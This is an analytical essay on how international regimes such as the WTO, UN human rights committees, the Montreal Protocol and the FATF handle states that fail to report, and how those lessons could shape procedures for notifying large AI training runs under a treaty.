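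Nobody can fine a government for failing to report unless it has agreed to pay. The penalty is usually embarrassment or the loss of some benefit, and political scientists disagree about how much these penalties matter.

### Do states need help or penalties?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep their treaties. States choose which treaties to join, help write them, and assign officials to follow them. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of staff or money, or the time it takes to change national law. Penalties do little about these problems, so Chayes and Chayes recommended clearer rules, practical help and persistent questioning instead. They also noted that sanctions are costly and that states rarely impose them.

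Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement has played little part in this, but disagreed that enforcement is therefore unnecessary. States often comply because the treaties they write require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states depart a long way from what they would otherwise do. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to stop it.

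By that measure, the same AI agreement would be shallow for some parties and deep for others. In a country with no large data centres, an official would spend an afternoon filing a nil return. The United States or China would have to give up secrecy about a technology that both regard as vital to their security. We could therefore infer very little from a high compliance rate about whether those two would report.

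The WTO's record doesn't fully fit either theory. Lack of capacity can explain why Guinea-Bissau is behind, but not why the United Arab Emirates is. And if shallow duties were enough to produce compliance, fewer members would have failed to submit a customs law that is already public. Governments neglect some duties because they are so minor that nobody complains. *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance* (Zaelke and Higdon, 2021) distinguishes between acting on expected consequences and acting on a sense of what is appropriate, and argues that compliance improves more when policymakers combine the two approaches. I think this is true of reporting if help comes first, because a state that has turned down help can no longer blame its silence on a lack of staff.

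### The WTO penalties that never passed

The United States tried to combine them in this way at the WTO. Its first draft, from late 2017, failed to win consensus at the ministerial meeting in Buenos Aires that December. It tried again in November 2018 with Argentina, Costa Rica, the EU and Japan, and Australia and Taiwan joined soon afterwards.

Under the 2018 text, which Kwa and Lunenborg reprint, a member that missed a deadline would first explain the delay, say when it expected to report and send whatever it already had. A developing country could list the notifications it couldn't manage and the help it needed. After a year, a member could ask the WTO's staff to research a missing notification and, with the member's approval, file it. Penalties would apply only to members that neither asked for help nor cooperated when they got it.

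| Time since the deadline | Penalties |
|---|---|
| One to two years | No chairing of WTO bodies; other members need not answer its questions when the WTO reviews their trade policies; a surcharge, with 5% suggested, on its contribution to the WTO budget; yearly reports on its missing notifications |
| Two to three years | All of the above, plus the title "Inactive Member" and speaking after every other member in formal meetings |

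These measures would end once the member caught up. The sponsors borrowed the idea from the WTO's rules for members that don't pay their contributions, who also lose the right to chair meetings after a year. But those rules contain no surcharge, and a member becomes "inactive" only when it is three years behind.

The 5% surcharge would have been a weak penalty. The WTO's budget is roughly 200 million Swiss francs, and the smallest members each pay 0.015% of it, or about 30,000 francs, so the surcharge would have cost them 1,500 francs a year. The United States, which pays about 11%, would have owed an extra 1.1 million, a trivial sum for its government. Being named and made to speak last would have hurt more, mainly for countries whose influence depends on what they say in meetings.

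The cleverest penalty was letting members refuse to answer questions from a member that hadn't reported, because that member would lose the benefit of the others' openness. The drawback is that once two rivals have both fallen behind on reporting, neither has to answer the other, and everyone learns less.

Kwa and Lunenborg objected that the penalties applied to any member without a "complete" notification, but the text did not specify who would judge completeness. When the United States described its farm subsidies in 2018, it left the question about their effects on trade largely unanswered, saying these were difficult to determine. A strict reader could have called that incomplete. They also objected that the text did not specify who would decide whether a member had cooperated with the WTO's staff, and that the staff might see confidential information while helping.

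They also argued that the proposal would change members' rights, in effect requiring some reports that members only "should" send. On their reading, a member could face penalties for an old gap even if it was now up to date. Poor countries would suffer most, since they are furthest behind on reporting. Those also three years behind on their contributions could no longer get technical assistance, so they couldn't have escaped the penalties by asking for it.

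The last point is a flaw, but it is easy to fix. The complaint about poor countries is weaker than it looks, because a developing country could protect itself by listing the help it needed, an option rich members did not have. If old gaps counted, the United States' own proposal would have penalized it for the import licensing questionnaires it had missed since 2001.

The sponsors then removed one penalty after another:

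- **November 2018.** China received the plan coldly, according to Agence Europe's *Reform of notification system, China suspicious*.
- **April 2019.** Canada and New Zealand had joined, which brought the sponsors to nine, and the penalties were still in the text, as Agence Europe (2019) reported. South Africa denounced it for the African Group and asked what evidence the sponsors had for their choice of agreements, according to Third World Network.
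- **July 2019.** A rival paper, the African Group, Cuba, India and Oman's *An Inclusive Approach to Transparency and Notification Requirements in the WTO* (2019), called punitive approaches "not acceptable". It asked for simpler forms and longer deadlines, and complained that some rich members took two years or more to report their farm support.
- **March 2020.** A new version exempted the least developed countries from the penalties, according to Third World Network. A later one dropped the financial penalties and added a transition period of several years, according to a WTO news item reposted by Graces.
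- **May 2022.** The ninth revision had no penalties left. India (2022) welcomed the changes but asked to extend the text to subjects on which rich countries report poorly, such as help with technology transfer.

The U.S.-led transparency proposal still didn't pass. By July 2022 more than a third of WTO members had co-sponsored it, but India and the African Group worried that it would create new obligations, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *As U.S.-led transparency proposal falters, backers lament WTO reform prospects* (2022). Canada called the discussion "deeply disappointing" and suspected that some of the misunderstandings were deliberate.

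So the penalties cannot have been the only obstacle. Some opponents probably feared that rich countries would use better information against them. At the ministerial conference in March 2026, India's commerce minister warned against using transparency rules to justify trade retaliation, according to Madhyamam's *India warns WTO against misuse of transparency norms in trade disputes*. Others may have distrusted the United States, which had made the proposal. In December 2025, USTR complained that members had never accepted the principle behind it. That same month, China told a WTO meeting that the United States had not promptly notified its own trade measures, according to HK01's *中國：美國未即時向世貿通報貿易措施 籲加強透明度維護貿易體系*.

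Any member likely to face a penalty could have vetoed the plan. The founders of an AI agreement could avoid such vetoes by writing the penalties into the original text, before anyone knows who will fall behind on reporting, but some states might then refuse to join.

The EU has since proposed that notified measures get better treatment than unreported ones. Its *EU Submission on WTO Reform* (2026) attributes poor reporting partly to a lack of incentives. The EU, Japan and the United States had outlined a tough version of this approach in January 2020. If one member counter-notified another's unreported subsidy, the WTO would treat that subsidy as prohibited unless the subsidizing member supplied the missing information by a deadline. No such rule looks close, since a General Council meeting in October 2026 ended without any decision on reform, according to McLoone (2026), in *WTO General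 Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### Reviewing a state that sends nothing

Other organisations have put pressure on persistent non-reporters for decades, with mixed results.

| Regime | Measures | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN human rights committees | Simpler reports and training, besides review in absence | About 13% of states fully up to date in early 2016 | Just under 20% in late 2019 |
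| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Urgent appeals, from 2017 | About two thirds of reports in by the yearly expert meeting | About the same |
| Montreal Protocol | Funding and an implementation committee | Roughly half of parties sent full data around 1990 | Nearly all do |
| Financial Action Task Force | Public grey list | More than 100 countries named over the years | More than 80 of them removed after reforms |

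States that join the main UN human rights treaties must report regularly to committees of independent experts. When a report is many years late, a committee can set a date to examine the country without it, using evidence from UN agencies, campaign groups and the press. The state can stop this by sending its report, or it can send officials to answer questions without a report. The committee then publishes its conclusions.

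The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, first reviewed a country without a report in 2002, when it examined the Gambia. The Gambia still hadn't sent a report by 2018, so the committee reviewed it again, though this time a new government sent a delegation. Malawi sent its first report, about 17 years late, soon after the committee reviewed it in the same way in 2011. The best argument for the procedure is that it produces a public assessment even when no report follows.

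The committees have also made reporting easier. Normally a state writes a long report, receives a list of questions about it and writes a second document in reply. Under a simplified procedure that the Committee against Torture introduced in 2007, the committee sends its questions first and the state's answers count as its report. This saves the government one round of work, but the committee's staff must research the country before receiving anything from its government.

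The share of states that are up to date with their reports rose after 2016, but four in five were still behind in 2019. The UN had also started a training programme at about that time, so the rise can't be credited to simpler reports alone. The committees already have a backlog, so they would struggle if every state reported.

The ILO's experts make a similar threat. Since 2017 they have sent urgent appeals to governments whose first report on a labour treaty is at least three years late, warning that they may examine the country using public information alone. The overall reporting rate has barely changed, but it covers all reports, so it could hide an improvement among the few governments that received appeals. Governments must also send copies of their reports to national trade unions and employers' groups. These groups can write to the ILO themselves, so the experts often hear from people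 inside a country whose government hasn't reported. An AI agreement could copy this by giving engineers' associations, cloud providers and research institutes the right to submit evidence about training runs.

The UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records about every five years, has had much better participation. Reviewers use three documents: a short national report, a summary of what UN bodies have found, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and others. The second and third are available even if the government doesn't cooperate. All 193 UN members took part in the first three rounds, between 2008 and 2022, although Israel missed its session in January 2013 and appeared nine months later.

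Many of the same governments are years late with their reports to the committees. The difference may come from the shorter report, the fixed date or the audience of foreign diplomats, but nobody has tested these separately. I suspect the fixed date matters a great deal, because a minister has to go to Geneva and speak.

### Paying for reports

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the best reporting record of these regimes. Parties must report each year how much of each chemical they produce, import and export. At first only about half sent complete figures, and most of the others were developing countries. Chayes and Chayes used these countries as an example of states that wanted to comply but could not.

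The parties responded by setting up a fund in 1990, which has spent billions of dollars helping developing countries stop using the chemicals. The fund also pays for a small ozone office in most of these countries. The office collects the data, so the country has an official whose salary depends on the duty to report.

If the data don't arrive, the treaty's secretariat asks why. The case then goes to an implementation committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions, which usually agrees on a plan with deadlines. A party can also bring its own problem to the committee, which makes asking for help less humiliating. The process is backed by penalties that include losing funding and the right to trade in the chemicals with other parties.

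The committee has used both with a large country, Russia, which announced in 1995 that it could not stop using the main ozone-damaging chemicals on time. The other parties restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and asked for yearly data, while foreign donors paid to close its factories. Russia objected to the restrictions, but production ended around 2000. Russia was short of money at the time, unlike a country able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

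Full reporting still didn't prevent cheating. Parties had reported almost no production of one banned chemical, CFC-11, since 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air samples to show that emissions were rising again, and a second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public. Scientists could detect this because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but a training run leaves no such trace.

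An AI agreement could copy the ozone offices for $5 million a year if it gave 100 countries $50,000 each towards the salary of a reporting official. This would probably increase the number of nil returns more than any penalty the WTO considered. It would not improve reporting of the largest runs, since the countries that host them can already afford the staff.

### Letting the banks enforce it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members and regional partners evaluate each other, and countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" until they complete agreed reforms. The FATF does not fine anyone, but banks check transactions with listed countries more carefully or avoid them.

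Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Pakistan completed 34 required actions between 2018 and 2022 to get off the list.

The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024. Its officials could evidently produce a lot of paperwork in under two years when the country's position as a financial centre was at stake, so its long failure to report subsidies to the WTO looks like a choice about priorities.

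For AI, the closest equivalent to the banks would be chip makers, cloud companies and their insurers. If a secretariat listed countries with overdue notices, sellers could ask more questions before shipping 100,000 chips to one of them. This would work best on countries that import their chips. Governments would also need to tell companies what to do about the list, because a chip maker, unlike a bank, has no general duty to investigate what its customers might be hiding. Listing a country wrongly could do a lot of damage, so the secretariat should list one only when nobody disputes that its report is missing.

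### Does pressure from peers work?

For *Fears of Peers?* (2019), Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen surveyed and interviewed participants in five peer reviews covering trade, human rights and corruption. Participants reported very different amounts of pressure. The differences depended on how each review worked and whether participants accepted pressure as a legitimate part of it, not on the subject or the organisation in charge.

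That is encouraging for a review of training runs, because it suggests good rules can make up for an awkward subject. But the study measured what participants felt, and officials who spend their careers on peer review may overestimate its influence. Diplomats can also feel embarrassed in Geneva without anything changing at home.

In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied the domestic effects of reporting under human rights treaties. Earlier research had linked regular reporting to better human rights, and they traced four ways this could happen. Officials absorb the treaty's standards by discussing them with experts. Ministries learn to collect data. Campaigners and journalists use the review to press their government. The committees' conclusions gradually shape the law. It is hard to rule out that governments that report regularly were improving anyway.

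Two of these four could help get training runs reported. A government that has to file notices will build an office that knows who owns the large clusters, and a published list of late notices would give legislators and journalists specific delays to ask about. Both take years, and the second works only in countries where people can criticise their government in public.

### What could move the United States or China?

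Peer pressure on a powerful state can fail completely. In November 2025 the United States did not attend its own Universal Periodic Review, and the Human Rights Council rescheduled the review for 2026. If the rules had required the review to proceed using the two documents that the state does not write itself, the United States would have gained less by staying away.

Economic pressure also works less well on countries with large economies. Banks that can avoid Pakistan can't avoid the United States, which issues the dollar. The FATF has never put the United States or China on its grey list, although its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for identifying the real owners of companies. A law Congress passed to fix this took effect in 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

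The threat of losing status has worked at least once. Under the UN Charter, a member that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The United States came close in 1999, but Congress approved a payment plan that November, and the country paid because it valued its vote. In a new AI agreement, countries might value a vote on the compute threshold similarly, but they would not value an earlier place in the speaking order as much.

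**Withholding information in return** is the fairest penalty between equals, and any party can apply it without a vote. It works only if the non-reporting state wants the information it would lose. When Russia stopped sending data under the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the United States withheld its own, and Russia did not resume before the treaty's term ended in February 2026. China and the United States may each want notice of the other's training runs badly enough to keep reporting, but the threat won't sway either one if it decides that its intelligence services already know enough.

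**Conditions on market access** look stronger, because they apply to developers and don't need their government's consent. Suppose an American developer earns €4 billion a year in the EU. If the EU barred a new model until someone reported the training run that produced it, each month's delay could cost the developer up to €330 million, far more than the fine's expected cost of €60 million. The developer would have a reason to press the US government to report the run.

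However, the American government could retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The condition would also put little pressure on Chinese developers that earn almost nothing in Europe, or that release their models for anyone to download. And it can't affect a military run, which produces nothing for sale.

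Reviewing a country in its absence needs the least cooperation from it. Other parties could publish what they know about large data centres, chips and models in a country that doesn't report, mark the gaps, and hold the discussion on the scheduled date. This wouldn't force the United States or China to disclose anything, but a government might reply to correct estimates that were too high, as with the WTO's two-month rule for counter-notifications.

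## How would a complete procedure work?

Researchers who propose AI treaties have written a lot about which training runs governments should report and who could stop those runs, but much less about what should happen when a report doesn't arrive. A fixed calendar could fill that gap. Governments would report every quarter, and if one stayed silent, the process would end nine months later with a vote on an inspection or a penalty.

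### What existing proposals would have governments report

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI because it could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require reporting of those above 10²² FLOP, the same thresholds as in the version on the If Anyone Builds It website. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

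A party would report runs between the two thresholds to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing before training began, so a run could not start if either failed to reply. In the website's version, a run eventually counts as approved if the agency does not reply.

A party that discovers an unapproved run must report it and halt it until the technical body lets it resume. That rule makes sense in a treaty meant to stop dangerous training, but it gives a government a reason not to search thoroughly for unapproved runs. Under a transparency regime, a government that found an unreported run could report it late and let it continue.

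| Proposal | What is reported | Who receives it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10²² FLOP, before they start; large chip clusters, every 90 days | Technical body overseen by the United States and China | Refusal or a pause; sanctions for violations |
| Belfield | The largest runs, before they start | The developer's own government | Risk assessment and, later, refusal |
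| Scholefield and colleagues | Cloud customers' use of compute | A designated authority | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| *The Closing Window* | Locations of major data centres; updates on internal AI capabilities | Other governments, which share the same in return | Talks on when to restrain development |

Belfield's international agency would set common standards and check compliance with them. It could start with simple checks, such as whether a company had notified the right country about a newly released model. Belfield also expects governments' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, to notify each other informally when a company plans to begin training.

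Neither the recommendations by Scholefield and colleagues nor the training article in MIRI's draft includes nil returns, questions between governments or deadlines for answers. Under the training article, the technical body asks the questions. The draft does set deadlines for chips, giving parties 120 days to register their large clusters and requiring 14 days' notice before they move any AI chips.

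*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Four require approval before training, five require reports on compute use, and six allow challenge inspections, which one party can request when it suspects another of a violation. None of the 34 kinds of measure the paper lists is a nil return or a written question from one government to another. However, the paper looks for technical ways to catch violations and leaves dispute procedures to others, so some of the proposals may still cover these.

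*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes enhanced scrutiny when a scheduled compliance report doesn't arrive, and compares this to the special inspections used for nuclear material. Inspecting after every missing report would be impractical if parties reported as badly as WTO members do. If half of 100 parties were late, inspectors would have to visit 50 countries, most of which would have nothing to inspect.

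### An invented year with three parties

The following calendar is illustrative, and no source proposes it. It puts several steps between a missing form and an inspection, each taken from an existing regime or an earlier proposal.

| Date | Step | Borrowed from | Did it work there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Quarterly returns due, including nil returns | US draft rule of 2024; UN arms register | The rule never took effect; most nil reports to the register stopped |
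| 16 January | Automatic list of late parties | WTO subsidies committee | Poorly: over half of members were still late after 16 months |
| 29 January | Offer of help | Montreal Protocol | Yes: nearly all parties now report |
| 14 February | Last day for questions (30 days) | Nuclear safety convention | Yes, but on a three-year cycle |
| 16 March | Answers due (30 days) | US draft rule of 2024 | Untested |
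| 7 April | Follow-up answers due (15 days) | WTO proposal of 2020, which allowed 30 | Never adopted |
| 30 April | Counter-notification | WTO subsidies agreement | Partly: China reported more for some years, then less |
| 14 May | Default entry | WTO rule on trade restrictions | Nobody had used it after almost three years |
| 15 September | Review in absence | UN human rights committees | Partly: it produces an assessment, but not always a report |
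| 15 October | Vote on inspection or penalty | Chemical Weapons Convention; Montreal Protocol | No challenge inspection so far; penalties and aid together worked on Russia |

Party A plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, which would take 58 days. It announces the run on 15 January, 60 days before training starts on 16 March. The other parties learn that the run will use between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a quarter of it will take place in Party B.

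The 30-day deadline for answers is longer than the 14 days suggested earlier, but the long notice compensates. Even a question sent on the last permitted day gets an answer by the day training starts. If Party B then takes a week to send a follow-up, the second answer arrives 22 days into training.

On 1 May, Party A's developer decides to extend the run with more reinforcement learning, for a new total of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This moves the run into a higher range, so Party A files an update on 5 May. Party B asks about it the next day and gets an answer by 5 June, 20 days before training ends.

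Party B files a nil return on 15 January, which contradicts Party A's notice. Party A asks why. Officials in Party B discover that a local company has rented out 25,000 chips without telling them, and they correct the return by 16 March.

**Party C** sends nothing, although it has a data centre with about 20,000 chips. Its name appears on the list of late parties the next day. If an official forgot the form, the secretariat's phone call on 29 January will probably be enough. If the ministry has no legal power to question the data centre's owner, the secretariat can help draft a law, but passing it may take a year. In that case, a plan with dates, like those the Montreal Protocol's committee agrees on with late parties, would be fairer than the later steps.

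Suppose Party C ignores the offer and the questions, and does not file the next return, due on 15 April. Party A writes to it privately the next day and files a counter-notification two weeks later. Party A has probably seen the site, because the site uses about 28 megawatts and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts. They add that a determined government might still hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

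Party C has 14 days to respond. When it doesn't, the secretariat lists the site in the public record as "about 20,000 chips, no training reported, unconfirmed". In July, Party C misses a third return and loses access to the other parties' notices. Those parties review the case in September using satellite images, chip sales and evidence from researchers, and vote a month later on what to do.

This procedure is far too slow to interrupt a hidden run. Between the missed deadline in January and the default entry in May, 20,000 chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the October vote, the total could reach 1.9 × 10²⁶, nearly as much as Party A originally announced. Parties with direct evidence of a run should therefore be able to skip the intermediate steps and call a vote.

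Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical checks that nobody has perfected. But inspectors who arrived in October might find only idle chips if the run had ended in August. The agreement would therefore have to require data centres to keep records of their large jobs, perhaps for two years, but a party that had hidden a run could destroy or falsify those records.

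Party C could also refuse to let inspectors in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requested a special inspection of two North Korean sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request made the dispute much harder to ignore, but inspectors didn't see the sites.

### The secretariat

Most of the secretariat's work would be clerical, so a handful of people could do it. Deciding whom they would work for is harder. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits, where each host government has supplied its own. China has taken part in the summits, which is an advantage, but Belfield would still have the host government lead the staff, so a government that was late with its own return might end up in charge of the list.

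AI safety institutes have more technical skill, and Scholefield and colleagues would let them set the compute threshold. However, they are national bodies, and China was not a founding member of their international network. MIRI's draft gives the work to a new organisation funded by the members of its executive council. At first those are only the United States and China, so either could cripple the organisation by withholding money. A small office inside an existing international organisation, funded by all the parties, would depend less on any one of them.

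The parties would also have to decide whether the staff could ask questions themselves. In a December 2025 paper, USTR described the WTO Secretariat's proper role as "fundamentally administrative, not substantive". It complained that the Secretariat's staff judged whether members' measures restricted trade, pushed for particular results in negotiations and did research that members had not authorised. The paper concerned trade, but an American government that held this view would probably resist an AI secretariat that investigated its companies.

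A purely clerical secretariat has drawbacks too. In the example, Party A noticed the contradiction in Party B's return because it involved Party A's own run. Small countries may have nobody to read the forms that closely, and allies may prefer not to embarrass each other.

One compromise would be to let the staff ask only questions that follow mechanically from the forms. They could ask about a blank field, shares of a run that don't add up, or a nil return from a country that another party has named as a host. They would not judge whether a run was dangerous or an answer honest. Such questions would have caught Party B's mistake without help from Party A, but the parties with satellites would still have had to raise Party C's data centre, which appeared on no form.

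### Can one party block a finding?

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Their council must also approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because they think no agreement would work without both countries. They also expect each country to check on the other independently.

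The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, so a country needs broad support to stop one. But no government appears to have requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, and nobody knows how well the rule would work against a major power.

A transparency regime can avoid many of these disputes by not voting on questions that depend only on dates. A return is late if it hasn't arrived by the deadline, and publishing that fact shouldn't require Party C's consent. The default entry can also be automatic, provided it is labeled "unconfirmed".

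Deciding whether the evidence shows an undeclared run requires judgement. The parties, excluding the accused, could decide by a two-thirds majority. No single party would then be able to block the decision, although a powerful country could still pressure its allies.

National security claims are more difficult. USTR insists that each country must judge its own essential security interests, and China may well want the same freedom for its military projects. If other parties could overrule such a claim, the United States and China might both refuse to join. A more realistic procedure would let each country decide for itself and have it publish how often it used the exception.

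### A few states or all of them?

Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers consider a two-party treaty more feasible in the short term, with the United States and China as the obvious pair. The two countries have most of the known AI computing power and could agree on a form fairly quickly. But a treaty between them would miss any part of a run that took place in a third country, as part of Party A's did, and would leave nobody neutral to judge a dispute.

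*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a first group of 33 countries, consisting of NATO's members and China. That group would include most of Europe but not the United Arab Emirates, Japan or India. For training runs, it would make more sense to choose the first members by where the chips are. The group could consist of the United States, China, the EU and any other country with a large cluster. Countries without one could join by filing the two-year nil statement described earlier.

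A small start would also suit the American position on trade. USTR wants the WTO to allow agreements whose benefits and duties apply only to the countries that sign, with others free to join later. It also argues that the WTO, with 166 members, is a poor place to discuss sensitive information about economic security, because that requires trust. Notices of training runs would be at least as sensitive.

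Belfield's plan gives other countries a strong reason to join, since only those with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. That might well persuade a country such as Party C. But the plan would put no pressure on the United States, which would largely control the supply, and its pressure on China would weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

The first agreement can leave some matters for later negotiation. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Villalobos and Maas for a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, so that the convention doesn't remain vague. An AI agreement could begin with returns and questions, and set a date for talks on inspections.

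Governments could also do without a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a suggestion by Heim and colleagues to follow the Financial Action Task Force's model of common standards and peer review. An American president would then not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, but Congress would probably still have to pass a reporting law before the United States had much to share.

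Members also need a way to leave. For an agreement that limits training compute, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. Roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. If Party C gave notice on 16 January, the day its name first appeared on the list, its membership would end on 16 May, two days after the default entry and four months before the review.

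The agreement should let parties leave on four months' notice, provided they first answer any outstanding questions and report every run that began while they were members. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, but Finke argues that a country is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom.
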